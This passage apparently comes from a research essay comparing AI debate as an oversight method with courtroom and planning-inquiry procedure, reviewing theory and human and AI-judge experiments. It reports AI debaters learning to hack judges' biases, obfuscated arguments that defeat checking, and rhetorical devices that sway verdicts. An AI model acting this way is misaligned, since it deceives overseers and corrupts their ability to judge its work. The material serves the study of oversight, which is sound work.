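With the ten intervals, Bob can give each of Alice's claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so whichever interval she picks is probably empty, and Bob's estimate is wrong by only ten percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, Bob's error is at most one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing, and Bob wins without finding the flaw.

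The protocol puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the argument, much as the developer must show that the houses would be safe. A hearing has no equivalent of the protocol's scoring. A resident could put the chance that the channel survey is wrong at one in ten, but nobody would reward the resident for an accurate estimate.

Under this protocol, Bob can also defeat a correct argument by casting slight doubt on many of its subclaims, so an honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a small number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with studies of a drug. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that it works. Ten of the 40 would have to fail before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. If each study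 has a 5% chance of being worthless, the chance of losing the majority is at most 20%, even if the studies tend to fail together. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100. A 1% chance of error in each step could then make the proof certain to fail, if no two errors ever coincided.

A dishonest Alice still loses on average when her argument is unstable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say debate needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. They expect small values of ρ where people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and legal arguments. This seems right for part of the flood dispute, such as estimating past water levels from a gauge, old photographs and marks on a bridge, but wrong for a computer model that gives the right answer only if a hundred settings are all correct. A developer with a sound model like this would lose a prover-estimator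 debate, and might also deserve to lose the appeal if nobody can confirm the settings.

Combining evidence is also harder when the pieces share a source. Five reports may agree only because all five rely on the same river gauge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems with shared training may produce more correlated work than people do. Its online version adds that debate has no good method yet for combining correlated evidence.

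The guarantee that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove is also an average over many debates. The rewards favour correct answers over the long run, but the judge may still get any particular question wrong. With ρ at 4 and three levels of subclaims, training would need on the order of 64 debates before the rewards began to favour honesty, compared with about 1,000 under the older recursive method with ten subclaims per level. The developer and the residents have only one appeal, and although barristers and consultants who appear repeatedly have a longer-term incentive to be honest, it depends on somebody later discovering their errors.

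The theorem was flawed in an earlier version of the paper, which defined stability incorrectly. Three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the mistake.

A third line of work asks how much the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, or yes-or-no facts, that a judge must inspect to decide correctly. Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and Bob points to one step as wrong. For a calculation of s simple steps, the judge needs at most

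log₂(s) + 3

bits. A calculation with about a million steps needs 23. Twenty of them tell the judge where Bob is pointing, two are the inputs to that step, and one is the result that Alice claimed. The researchers show that the number stays this small, growing only with the logarithm of the question's size, for every problem that an efficient debate can decide.

They call the technique cross-examination, and a good advocate does something similar by taking a witness straight to the doubtful line on page 143. If the residents could always do this, it wouldn't matter much that AI had made the developer's report ten times longer. But the theorem gives Bob unlimited power to find the error, however long Alice's text is, so it doesn't protect against obfuscated arguments. Reading a single bit is also much easier than deciding whether a statistical curve suits a short river record. *Debate Training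 Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 study in which AI debaters trained before an AI judge, notes in its discussion of limitations that checking an answer is much harder when it requires deriving the answer independently than when it requires spotting a local mistake.

### An opponent who is able and willing to attack

Every version of the theory relies on the opposing debater to attack the other's arguments. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that a stronger debater will probably win even from a position that favours the weaker one. Unlike AI researchers, inquiries cannot ensure that the two sides are equally strong.

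Bob must also want to expose his opponent's mistakes. If one side's win were not the other's loss, both debaters could benefit from a debate that made both answers look good, and each might keep quiet about the other's mistakes. The main parties to a planning appeal can share interests in this way, for example when a developer and a council both want the houses built. Objections from residents and the inspector's own questions partly make up for the missing criticism.

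### Judges with blind spots

A judge's random mistakes do limited harm in training because they cancel out over many debates, but systematic mistakes do not cancel out. In a comment, Irving describes debate as a shortcut through a large computation that somebody could in principle carry out in full. If the judge is biased, even the full computation may give the wrong answer, and a better shortcut can correct only part of the error.

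In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) considers a judge who is wrong about at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, when nobody knows which ones. He proposes letting one debater, Bob, overrule the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions, so that the other, Alice, wins only if her argument would still succeed. It is hard to decide which set of questions ε should be measured over. An inspector may be right about 99% of the questions that normally come up at inquiries but wrong about most questions in an unfamiliar area of hydrology, and debaters who are trying to win may end up arguing about that area.

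A reader of Irving's proposal objected that Bob could use the whole allowance on the few answers that matter to the dispute, in which case hardly any claim would survive. Questions about flood statistics probably make up less than 1% of what an inspector decides, so an allowance of 1% might let the residents overrule every one of them. Nor can anyone measure ε where the right answers are unknown. One suggestion in the discussion was to raise ε until the method stops being useful and then lower it a little, but this would base the margin on usefulness rather than safety.

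Judge hacking occurs when an AI system learns to exploit a judge's biases and prior beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) credit Voudouris, Witte and Akata with showing that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) explains that debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots even when they are evenly matched with each other.

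In the run-off debate, suppose the inspector believes that peat always soaks up rain, when the peat upstream is already waterlogged and sheds most of it. A dishonest developer can put the whole shortfall in the figures for the peat. The residents make no mistakes and trace the error to one hectare of bog, but the inspector checks the figure for that hectare, finds it reasonable, and decides for the developer.

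Advocates have always studied the people they appear before, but an AI system in training can come close to arguing thousands of practice cases before the same judge, which no human advocate can do. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* concludes that, with current models and methods, debaters will hack the judge by default unless researchers restrict them. A litigant who used AI to rehearse arguments against a simulated judge would bring some of the same risk into a real hearing.

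Voudouris proposes a jury of human judges as a partial remedy, which helps when the jurors make different mistakes. If eleven jurors each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If a shared misconception lowers each juror's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, which is worse than a single juror. Carro and colleagues saw the same danger in panels of identical AI judges, where voting preserved the error that most of them shared. Criminal juries and planning committees have several members, but an inspector usually decides alone. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues also argue that a jury must hold up against the worst claims a debater could steer towards, so good results on typical questions are not enough.

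### The human premise in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such an argument would need if developers relied on debate to train an AI system. Two of its premises are that the structure of the debate tends to bring out the truth and that the judges are competent. Since developers would use an AI simulation of human judges for most debates, the second premise requires that people's own judgments have only limited systematic error, and that the simulation has only limited systematic error relative to those judgments. The first requirement also applies to inspectors and jurors, but the second does not, because they judge hearings directly.

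Buhl and colleagues also describe ways the structure could fail. A debater might define a term differently in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last step would miss the change. In the flood appeal, "hundred-year flood" could include an allowance for climate change in one chapter but not in another. An inspector who reads the whole report might notice, which is a benefit of the slow reading that debate is meant to avoid. Some truths may also be knowable only through long experience with many examples. A hydrologist who has studied many small rivers may rightly distrust a flood estimate without being able to break the reasons into steps.

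Researchers can test judges on questions with known answers. For other questions, Buhl and colleagues suggest checking whether human judgment looks roughly reasonable or shows known biases, but they accept that judges may have biases nobody has identified. They also do not specify how low systematic error must be. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied a closely related problem for decades by showing mock jurors testimony from opposing experts.

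## Experiments with human experts arguing before lay judges

Some experimenters set problems with known answers, have people who know the answer argue about it, and count how often judges who don't know it get it right. Others present a staged trial to students or members of the public acting as jurors, and vary the quality of the expert evidence. None of the experiments described here involved AI, the materials were short, and the decisions had no real consequences. But the experiments can test several of the five assumptions separately.

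### Experts who know the answer and may lie

In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) recruited 324 people from undergraduate classes at a large public university and gave them maths problems from the SAT, the American college admission test. Each problem had two possible answers and a 60-second time limit. Subjects earned 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave a problem blank. A control group worked alone.

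For the other groups, the experimenter picked two subjects at random before each problem and showed them the right answer. Each expert then reported "a" or "b" to the rest, and was free to lie. One expert gained 50 cents for every subject who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who didn't. The other expert's payments were reversed. Everybody knew that one expert was on their side and the other was not, but only the experts knew which was which.

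In theory, subjects should ignore such reports. If the experts disagree, subjects can't tell which one is lying, and even agreement should prove nothing, because the hostile expert has no reason to help. Boudreau and McCubbins estimated that competition alone raised the chance of a right answer by 14 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to 28 points. A simpler version of their analysis found a significant gain in accuracy but none in earnings. Their abstract says that competition allowed jurors to improve their decisions, but their later summary, that it "tended not to help subjects, in the aggregate", fits the results better.

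Most of the benefit came from problems on which both experts told the truth. In those cases, the chance of a right answer rose by 37 percentage points. Subjects seem to have assumed that two matching reports were true, and this assumption was nearly always correct because both experts lied on only two occasions. It is less safe when both parties draft with the same AI system, because they may share its mistakes.

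In some other groups, an extra rule fined experts $15, $5 or $1 for every false report. Compared with working alone, these fines raised the chance of a right answer by 56, 50 and 51 percentage points. Under the $15 fine, an expert does best by telling the truth whatever anyone else does, because a hostile expert with the usual audience of 11 could gain at most $5.50 by lying. The $1 fine should have been too small to deter lying, since each subject whom a lie turns from the right answer to the wrong one is worth a dollar to the hostile expert, and fooling two people would more than cover the fine. The experts still told the truth about as often as they did under the $15 fine, so something besides money probably kept them from lying. Training that rewards an AI debater only for winning would not give it the same restraint.

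In the verification groups, the experimenter replaced false reports with true ones before anybody else heard them, on either all or half of the problems. Replacing them every time raised the chance of a right answer by 54 percentage points. Replacing them half the time raised it by 23 points, or by 46 if an expert caught lying also lost $1. Without a fine, the prospect of a check did not make the experts significantly more honest.

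These results support the assumption that liars must be penalized, but they don't address the hard problem of detecting falsehoods. The experimenter could fine and correct the experts because the experimenter knew the answers. Nobody knows the answers at a planning inquiry, so the developer will face no penalty for a false flood estimate unless somebody shows that it is false.

The groups that heard reasons came closest to a debate. Each expert could stay silent or recommend an answer and give a reason, either from a menu of sound and unsound ones or in their own words. They had three turns each and could reply to one another, and in some sessions each turn cost them $1. The subjects then read the transcript and had the usual 60 seconds. The friendly expert always told the truth and the hostile expert always lied, so the subjects always faced a disagreement. Even so, their chance of a right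 answer rose by 43 or 44 points over working alone. This is direct evidence of a truth advantage, because the subjects tended to side with the better reasons even though nobody fined or corrected the liar.

### Easy problems and hard ones

Those figures are averages over all subjects and problems. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, used the same experimental design to test which subjects benefited and on which problems. They split the subjects at the median SAT maths score and called a problem difficult if fewer than half of the control group solved it. The table gives their estimates of earnings per problem, in cents. For scale, someone who answered every problem and got 57% right would earn 7 cents a problem, and someone who got 85% right would earn 35.

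| Condition | Lower SAT scores | Higher SAT scores | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Competing experts | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| With free reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| With reasons at $1 a turn | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |
| With a $1 fine for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| With a $15 fine for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| With certain verification | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |

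Competition alone did not help subjects with lower scores, who earned 7 cents a problem after hearing the two experts and 9 cents without them. Subjects with higher scores did slightly better with the experts, perhaps because they could work out part of the answer themselves and so tell who was lying. If so, competing testimony is least useful to judges who can't work out any of the answer themselves.

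Fines brought the two groups almost level. Reasons helped the lower scorers, who earned more than three times as much with reasons as without, but probably did not bring them level. Boudreau and McCubbins say that reasons did close the gap, since the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. But the gap with free reasons was 7 cents, the same as the gap among people working alone, which was significant. When reasons cost $1 a turn, the gap was 11 cents, compared with 12 cents with no reasons.

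The paper's term for the lower scorers, "unsophisticated", is also relative. Their scores ranged from the 27th to the 87th percentile of test-takers, so many of them were better at maths than most people who sit the test. A real jury would include people much less familiar with the subject.

Reasons made no difference on hard problems, where people most needed help. Subjects earned 12 cents with reasons and 13 without. On easy problems, free reasons raised earnings from 25 cents to 45. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the arguments about hard problems were too difficult to follow, or turned into accusations of lying. The two papers are consistent, because the large average gain from reasons in 2008 came from problems that most people could solve anyway.

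This matters for the assumption that the judge can follow the decisive point. In the invented flood-risk appeal, the culvert is like an easy problem, and the choice of statistical method is like a hard one. Fines and guaranteed verification raised earnings on hard problems by changing what the experts reported, so the subjects no longer had to follow the argument.

The estimates are rough. Verification on half of the problems, which the table omits, gave a loss of 9 cents on hard problems. Adding a $1 fine turned this into a gain of 43 cents, more than the same subjects earned on easy problems. A few estimates exceed 50 cents, the most anyone could earn. The finding that reasons failed on hard problems is better supported than most of the figures, because it appears both when reasons were free and when they cost money.

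### The cost of listening

The subjects could read the transcript for free. Boudreau and McCubbins describe related experiments by McCubbins and Rodriguez (2006), in which 97% of people chose to receive information from others when it was free, 50% when there was a small charge, and 4% when the charge was larger. When there was a charge for exchanging reasons, people also answered fewer problems correctly than those who could not communicate at all.

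The drop would be less steep at an inquiry because an inspector has a duty to read the evidence, though the inspector can still skim it. The experts in these experiments made at most three short statements each, and in some sessions paid for every one. The assumption that the judge has enough attention looks weakest when statements are easy to make but still take effort to read.

### Opposing experts in staged trials

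Unlike experiments with maths problems, staged trials include witnesses and lawyers, but they usually have no known right answer. Many researchers therefore vary the quality of the science in an expert's testimony and check whether jurors respond to the difference. Jurors who reach the same verdicts whether the research is sound or badly flawed are not judging the research.

In its 1993 *Daubert* decision, the Supreme Court expected that cross-examination, contrary evidence and instructions on the burden of proof would limit the damage if bad science reached a jury. This gave psychologists a specific claim to test.

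Levett and Kovera (2008) tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors recognise flawed research. Mock jurors read a written trial transcript in which the defence called an expert, whose research was sound in some versions and flawed in others. The prosecution called no expert, an expert who gave standard opposing testimony, or an expert who addressed the defence expert's methods. Jurors who read opposing testimony were more likely to convict, whether or not the defence expert's research was sound and whether or not the opposing expert had discussed its methods. The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of both experts but did not help them tell good research from bad.

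To illustrate the distinction with invented numbers, suppose that 60% of jurors accept an expert's conclusion whether the research is sound or flawed. An opponent who improved their judgement might raise acceptance of sound research to 70% and lower acceptance of flawed research to 30%. An opponent who only made them sceptical would lower both to 40%, harming an expert who is right as much as one who is wrong.

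Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, attributes the effect to two beliefs that come to mind when experts disagree. One is that experts are "hired guns" who say what their clients pay for. The other is that if two experts disagree, scientists in general must disagree too. People can hold either belief without paying any attention to the research.

Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, found the same general scepticism in three further studies with different materials, including a sexual harassment trial and a murder trial. She also tested changes to how opposing experts testify, but concluded that these needed more research. However, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera's review of her own field, Jones and Kovera (2015) found that an opposing expert did help when a visual demonstration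 showed jurors the flaws in a study and why they undermined its conclusions.

These findings count against the truth advantage, at least for flaws in research methods. They also suggest that AI could make decisions worse, because it makes competent-sounding replies easy to produce. If any such reply makes a jury doubt sound evidence, a party with no scientific support gains by filing one. How far the effect would carry over is uncertain. A court would still want a human witness to support the reply, and an inspector who has heard dozens of experts may react differently from somebody reading a transcript for the first time.

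### Cross-examination by someone who knows what to ask

Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) tested cross-examination in a case about a hostile work environment. In some versions the expert relied on research with poor construct validity, meaning that it did not measure what it was supposed to measure. Cross-examination did not make jurors more sensitive to the problem. Chorn and Kovera (2019) found the same with an unreliable psychological test. However, the Association for Psychological Science review also describes an experiment by Austin and Kovera (2015) in which scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors recognise that a study lacked a control group.

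The type of flaw may explain the difference. Most people can see why it matters that nobody measured what happens without the treatment, once a lawyer has pointed it out. Whether a questionnaire measures hostility is harder to settle with a few questions. If so, this resembles the maths experiments, where argument helped people with problems that were already within their reach.

Cross-examination also requires someone who can find the flaw. Kovera, Russano and McAuliff (2002) gave lawyers a description of an expert's study and asked how they would respond. Whatever the quality of the study, 95% said they would ask the court to exclude the testimony. In their plans for cross-examination, the lawyers rarely mentioned the real defects in the research, and they questioned the validity of the good study as often as that of the bad ones. Experts who were asked to testify against the study did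 identify the flaws.

A lawyer without an expert is therefore likely to attack sound and unsound science alike, so a side that cannot afford an expert is at a disadvantage even if it has a good advocate. AI could improve decisions by giving such a lawyer a short list of real defects to ask about. The experiments give no direct evidence that it would, and the same tool could just as easily produce plausible objections to a good study.

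Jurors who cannot assess the research tend to judge the witness instead. In an experiment by Schweitzer that the National Institute of Justice describes, a forensic scientist's experience appeared to influence jurors more than the scientific validation of the methods did, although experience did not seem to change the verdicts. An AI-generated report has no professional experience for jurors to consider, so they might judge it by the reputation of whoever presents it.

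### Experts who do not know which side is paying

The suspicion that paid experts favour their clients has some basis. Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, point out that American litigants choose their own experts, coach them, and keep paying them only while their opinions stay favourable. They cite a comparison of X-ray readings in asbestos cases, in which radiologists working for claimants' lawyers found abnormalities 95.9% of the time and a panel of reviewers found them 4.5% of the time. The reviewers were working for defence lawyers, so they may not have been neutral either.

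A blinded expert reviews the case for an intermediary, without knowing which side requested the review. To find out whether jurors would trust such experts more, Robertson and Yokum showed 275 mock jurors an online video of a staged medical malpractice trial with two medical experts. They randomly varied whether one of the experts or neither was blinded. With no blinded expert, 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent. A blinded expert doubled the odds of a favourable verdict for the side that called them, and changed the simulated damages by more than $100,000. Doubling the odds of a negligence finding would raise that 46% share to about 63%, and halving them would lower it to about 30%.

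The experiment measured jurors' trust in blinded experts, not accuracy. Robertson and Yokum had written negligent care into the script, so "negligent" was the right verdict. Fewer than half of the jurors in the control condition reached it. A blinded expert for the claimant made that verdict more likely, but a blinded expert for the doctor made it less likely. Jurors gave extra weight to the blinding whichever way the expert testified. In a real case that might be sensible, since an expert who doesn't know who is paying has less reason to favor one side.

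The benefit then depends on how many opinions a party may collect. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, a page promoting the idea, explains that a party may drop an unfavourable blinded opinion without telling anyone and then hire an expert in the usual way. But the party cannot get a second blinded opinion, and the intermediary certifies that only one blinded expert was consulted. If each blinded expert is right 80% of the time, a party in the wrong has a 20% chance of a favourable opinion. If it could ask three experts and keep the best answer, its chance would be 49%. A party can put the same question to an AI system as often as it likes and file only the answer it prefers, and the judge will not normally know how many times it asked.

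Many mock-jury experiments measure only individual verdicts, although real jurors discuss the case. *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016) reports that the effect of blinding experts persisted after deliberation. Mock juries in a civil case found blinded experts more credible and their discussions reflected this, although other facts and competing cultural values also mattered a good deal. In a criminal case, a blinded defence expert made acquittal more likely, but a blinded prosecution expert had no similar effect.

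### Two advocates or one investigator

All of these experiments took the adversarial procedure as given. A smaller group compared it with an inquisitorial one. The most famous result comes from Thibaut and Walker's *Procedural Justice* (1975), which argued from a series of experiments that people regard adversarial procedures as fairer, largely because the parties control the presentation of their own case. Later studies include Sevier (2020), which ran three experiments on what people want from a conflict and which features of a procedure they put first.

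Fairness in this sense concerns who gets heard. Residents who have put their own case may more readily accept losing the flood-risk appeal, which is valuable whether or not the inspector understood the hydrology. But their acceptance is not evidence that the decision was accurate, and it does not support the case for AI debate, where the debaters' satisfaction does not matter.

Thibaut, Walker and a colleague came closer to measuring accuracy in an experiment published in 1972. They biased some decision-makers before the case began, then had either two people present the facts, one for each side, or one person present them all. The bias influenced decisions less when two people presented. This is an advantage when a judge starts out against one party, but it may not extend to a technical misconception that neither advocate knows about, such as the inspector's belief that peat always soaks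 up rain.

Block and colleagues (2000) measured accuracy directly. In their disputes, one party deserved to win, and the other deserved to lose and held a hidden fact that would discredit its case. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled the evidence and a referee listened passively until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the investigation and the parties were only witnesses.

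The inquisitorial procedure revealed more and produced more accurate decisions when the deserving party had no idea what its opponent was hiding, but the adversarial procedure did better on both counts when the deserving party had a clue to the hidden fact. The deserving party had the same motive to expose a falsehood in both cases, but the motive was only useful when the party knew roughly where to look. A party facing an obfuscated argument has the same difficulty knowing where to look.

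Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, used the cases in which the hidden fact never came out to test Shin's prediction that a judge can learn from a party's failure to produce proof. Their decision-makers did not reason as Shin supposed. Those in the adversarial procedure were more inclined to divide the money equally than those who had investigated for themselves, and in a 2004 version of the analysis they were also less accurate. The advantage Shin predicted for adversarial procedure therefore seems to require a more careful judge than the ones in the laboratory.

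An inspector has to allow or dismiss an appeal and can't choose an outcome in between, but the point about clues still applies. Suppose the developer has an unpublished survey showing that the culvert is half blocked. If the residents have never heard of the survey, AI can write them a longer objection but can't bring the survey to light, and the inspector's own questions have a better chance of uncovering it. If the developer's two hundred pages mention the survey in passing, an AI system that reads them all may find that clue, and the residents' advocate will know what to ask for.

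## Experiments with AI debaters and human judges

Researchers usually compare AI debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues unopposed for an assigned answer. In most experiments the consultant defends the wrong answer about half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would be right about half the time. The difference in judges' accuracy between debate and consultancy shows how much an opponent helps. Inspectors encounter both conditions, because opponents challenge only some AI-generated analyses.

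### Texts that the judge could not see

The early results depended on who could read the source text. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people debate questions about long reading passages, and one or two turns of debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a passage but hid it from the judge. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, debate helped in this setup when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judge and found that debate between AI debaters helped. Human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

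Kenton and colleagues (2024) also ran debates on subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic, in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the results, judges in these debates did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the early gains came from finding evidence rather than from checking it better. Suppose the question is why a character sold her house, and one sentence on page 12 gives the reason. The honest debater can quote that sentence, and in some experiments the judge could see that a quotation was genuine. The dishonest debater has nothing as good to quote. This is close to the situation Milgrom and Roberts modelled, in which the party with the proof has a reason to produce it. If the judge already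 has page 12, the honest debater has much less to add.

The parties at an inquiry exchange their documents, so no text is formally hidden, but two hundred pages that nobody has time to read closely are partly hidden in practice. An opponent who points out the one line that matters helps the inspector in the same way that a debater helps a judge by quoting a hidden text. The early experiments support using an opponent for this purpose. They are much weaker evidence about a dispute over flood statistics, where the inspector can see all the data and still can't tell which method is better.

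The early comparisons may also have overstated debate's advantage over consultancy. Elasky and colleagues point out that consultancy performs badly when the experimenter forces the consultant to defend an answer it would not have given.

### Claude Opus 4.5 on unfamiliar technologies

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a test with no hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten technologies, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false statement was that the United States paid for exploratory research and then dropped the idea as unworkable. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never flew will tend to choose the false statement.

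Each judge chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two statements over three rounds, with up to 100 words a turn, and the judge chose again. In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for one statement and the judge could question that copy. The researchers recruited people online, told them not to look anything up, and analysed 507 human judgments across five conditions. The voting rows in the table reuse judgments from the debate conditions.

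| Condition | Judges | Right at the start | Right at the end | Mean confidence, start / end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 / 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 / 68 |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 / 57 |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 56 / 71 |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 57.1% | 63 / 76 |
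| Debate, then a majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | 58 / 68 |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | 58 / 68 |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% after an ordinary debate was statistically significant. Nineteen judges switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. With a consultant, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one.

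The result is encouraging but modest. The debate group happened to start about ten points below the consultancy group, which gave it more room to improve, and it finished only nine points ahead. With 92 judges, a final score of 57.6% is also compatible with a true rate of 50%. Most of the gain came from judges who had started with a false belief about the technology in general. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so even after reading an AI's case for the truth they did slightly worse than if they had guessed. An inspector who misunderstands how peat absorbs rain might improve by a similar amount and still get the answer wrong.

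Judges' confidence rose by 16 points with a consultant, more than in any other condition, while their accuracy fell slightly. If an inspector at a hearing reacts the same way, an AI-generated analysis that nobody answers will make the inspector more confident in the decision but no more likely to be right.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carried over by asking some judges about a related point that the debaters had not discussed. Those judges were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as after an ordinary debate. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the score was not significantly above chance.

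### Voting, discussion and AI judges

The best human result, 65.3%, came from giving more weight to the votes of more confident judges. The 216 judges each read one debate and judged it alone. The researchers later sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and calculated what each group would have decided. Weighting the votes by confidence produced two more correct decisions out of 72 than a simple majority did, which is too small a difference to recommend it.

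Ordinary averaging could explain the rest. Across the three conditions that supplied the votes, about 59% of judges were right after the debate. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, and the simple majority was right 62.5% of the time.

In another condition, groups of mostly two to four members discussed the debate with a neutral coordinator for three to ten minutes. The discussion did not measurably improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% just before it and 62.2% after. A planning committee could even lose the benefit of having several members if one persuasive councillor speaks before the others have formed a view.

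Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges across more than 75,000 decisions. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed statistical significance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly without debate, so they had little room to improve. These results are weak evidence about human judges who don't know the answers beforehand.

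Researchers also tested panels of AI judges, giving some judges a false background belief and others a true one. When three copies of the same model discussed a debate, a judge alone in holding the true belief abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time, and a judge alone in holding the false belief switched to the correct answer 17.7% of the time. Forcing the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven built from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The models were also assigned different personalities, so the experiment does not show which kind of variety helped.

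### Judges who already hold an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have firm views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with reference sources to cite, and the judges could ask questions between rounds.

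Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions. Rahman and colleagues' abstract reports improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures are the differences between final accuracy in debate and in consultancy. The difference for sceptics was not statistically significant. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The difference was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

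In the consultancy sessions, a single AI argued to the judge without an opponent, and it was often persuasive even when it was wrong. Judges who started out right changed sides 51% of the time when the consultant was wrong. Correct consultants had an advantage, as judges who started out wrong changed sides 75% of the time when the consultant was right. Among mainstream judges, 8.6% of debate sessions ended with a correct judge changing to the wrong answer, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

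Two experiments, with different models and subjects, found that an opponent made people more accurate and that an AI arguing alone did not. This is the best experimental evidence that someone should answer an AI-generated analysis before a decision-maker relies on it. It does not show that a hearing with AI on both sides is better than a hearing with no AI, because neither experiment included a hearing with no AI.

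### Jargon, length and other devices

In those experiments, the AI debaters were told to persuade but not given a particular trick to use. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether presentation can change a verdict when the evidence stays the same. It used four detective stories with known solutions. In each six-turn debate, one AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The debaters could interpret the facts of the story but not invent any.

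The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four devices. The anchoring version built that side's later arguments around facts from its opening. The fallacy version used flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options. The jargon version used technical, legal or professional-sounding terms that added no substance, and the long version used more words and an extra supporting reason. This gave 68 debates, four of them unaltered. Each of 369 people read one debate, without seeing the original story, and chose the side they thought was accusing the culprit.

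Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used a device (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The first speaker was chosen by 66.9% of judges when the first speaker used a device and by 49.7% when the second speaker did. The effect is half of that 17-point gap.

In the unaltered debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker. Giving that speaker a device did not visibly raise that share, so all of the change came from helping the second speaker. However, only 72 people judged unaltered debates, and chance could explain the pattern.

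No single device had a statistically significant effect. The estimates were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. The differences between them could easily be due to chance, so the experiment gives no reason to worry more about long submissions than about technical ones.

The debates were also not typical. Six AI models first judged every manipulated debate, and the researchers generated new versions until at least one model moved towards the side the device favoured and none moved away from it. The 8.6-point figure therefore comes from debates that had already swayed an AI judge, and ordinary jargon may well have less effect. However, a party to an appeal could use a similar selection process by drafting ten versions of an objection and filing the one that does best with a simulated inspector.

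Even in the unaltered debates, only about 51% of judges picked the right side, which is roughly what guessing would achieve. The test was hard because the researchers had chosen innocent suspects whom readers of the original stories tended to blame. But the truth advantage was supposed to help in this situation, where a false account looks plausible until somebody attacks it.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this difference, because the order was fixed within each story. The truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and those where it spoke first may have been easier.

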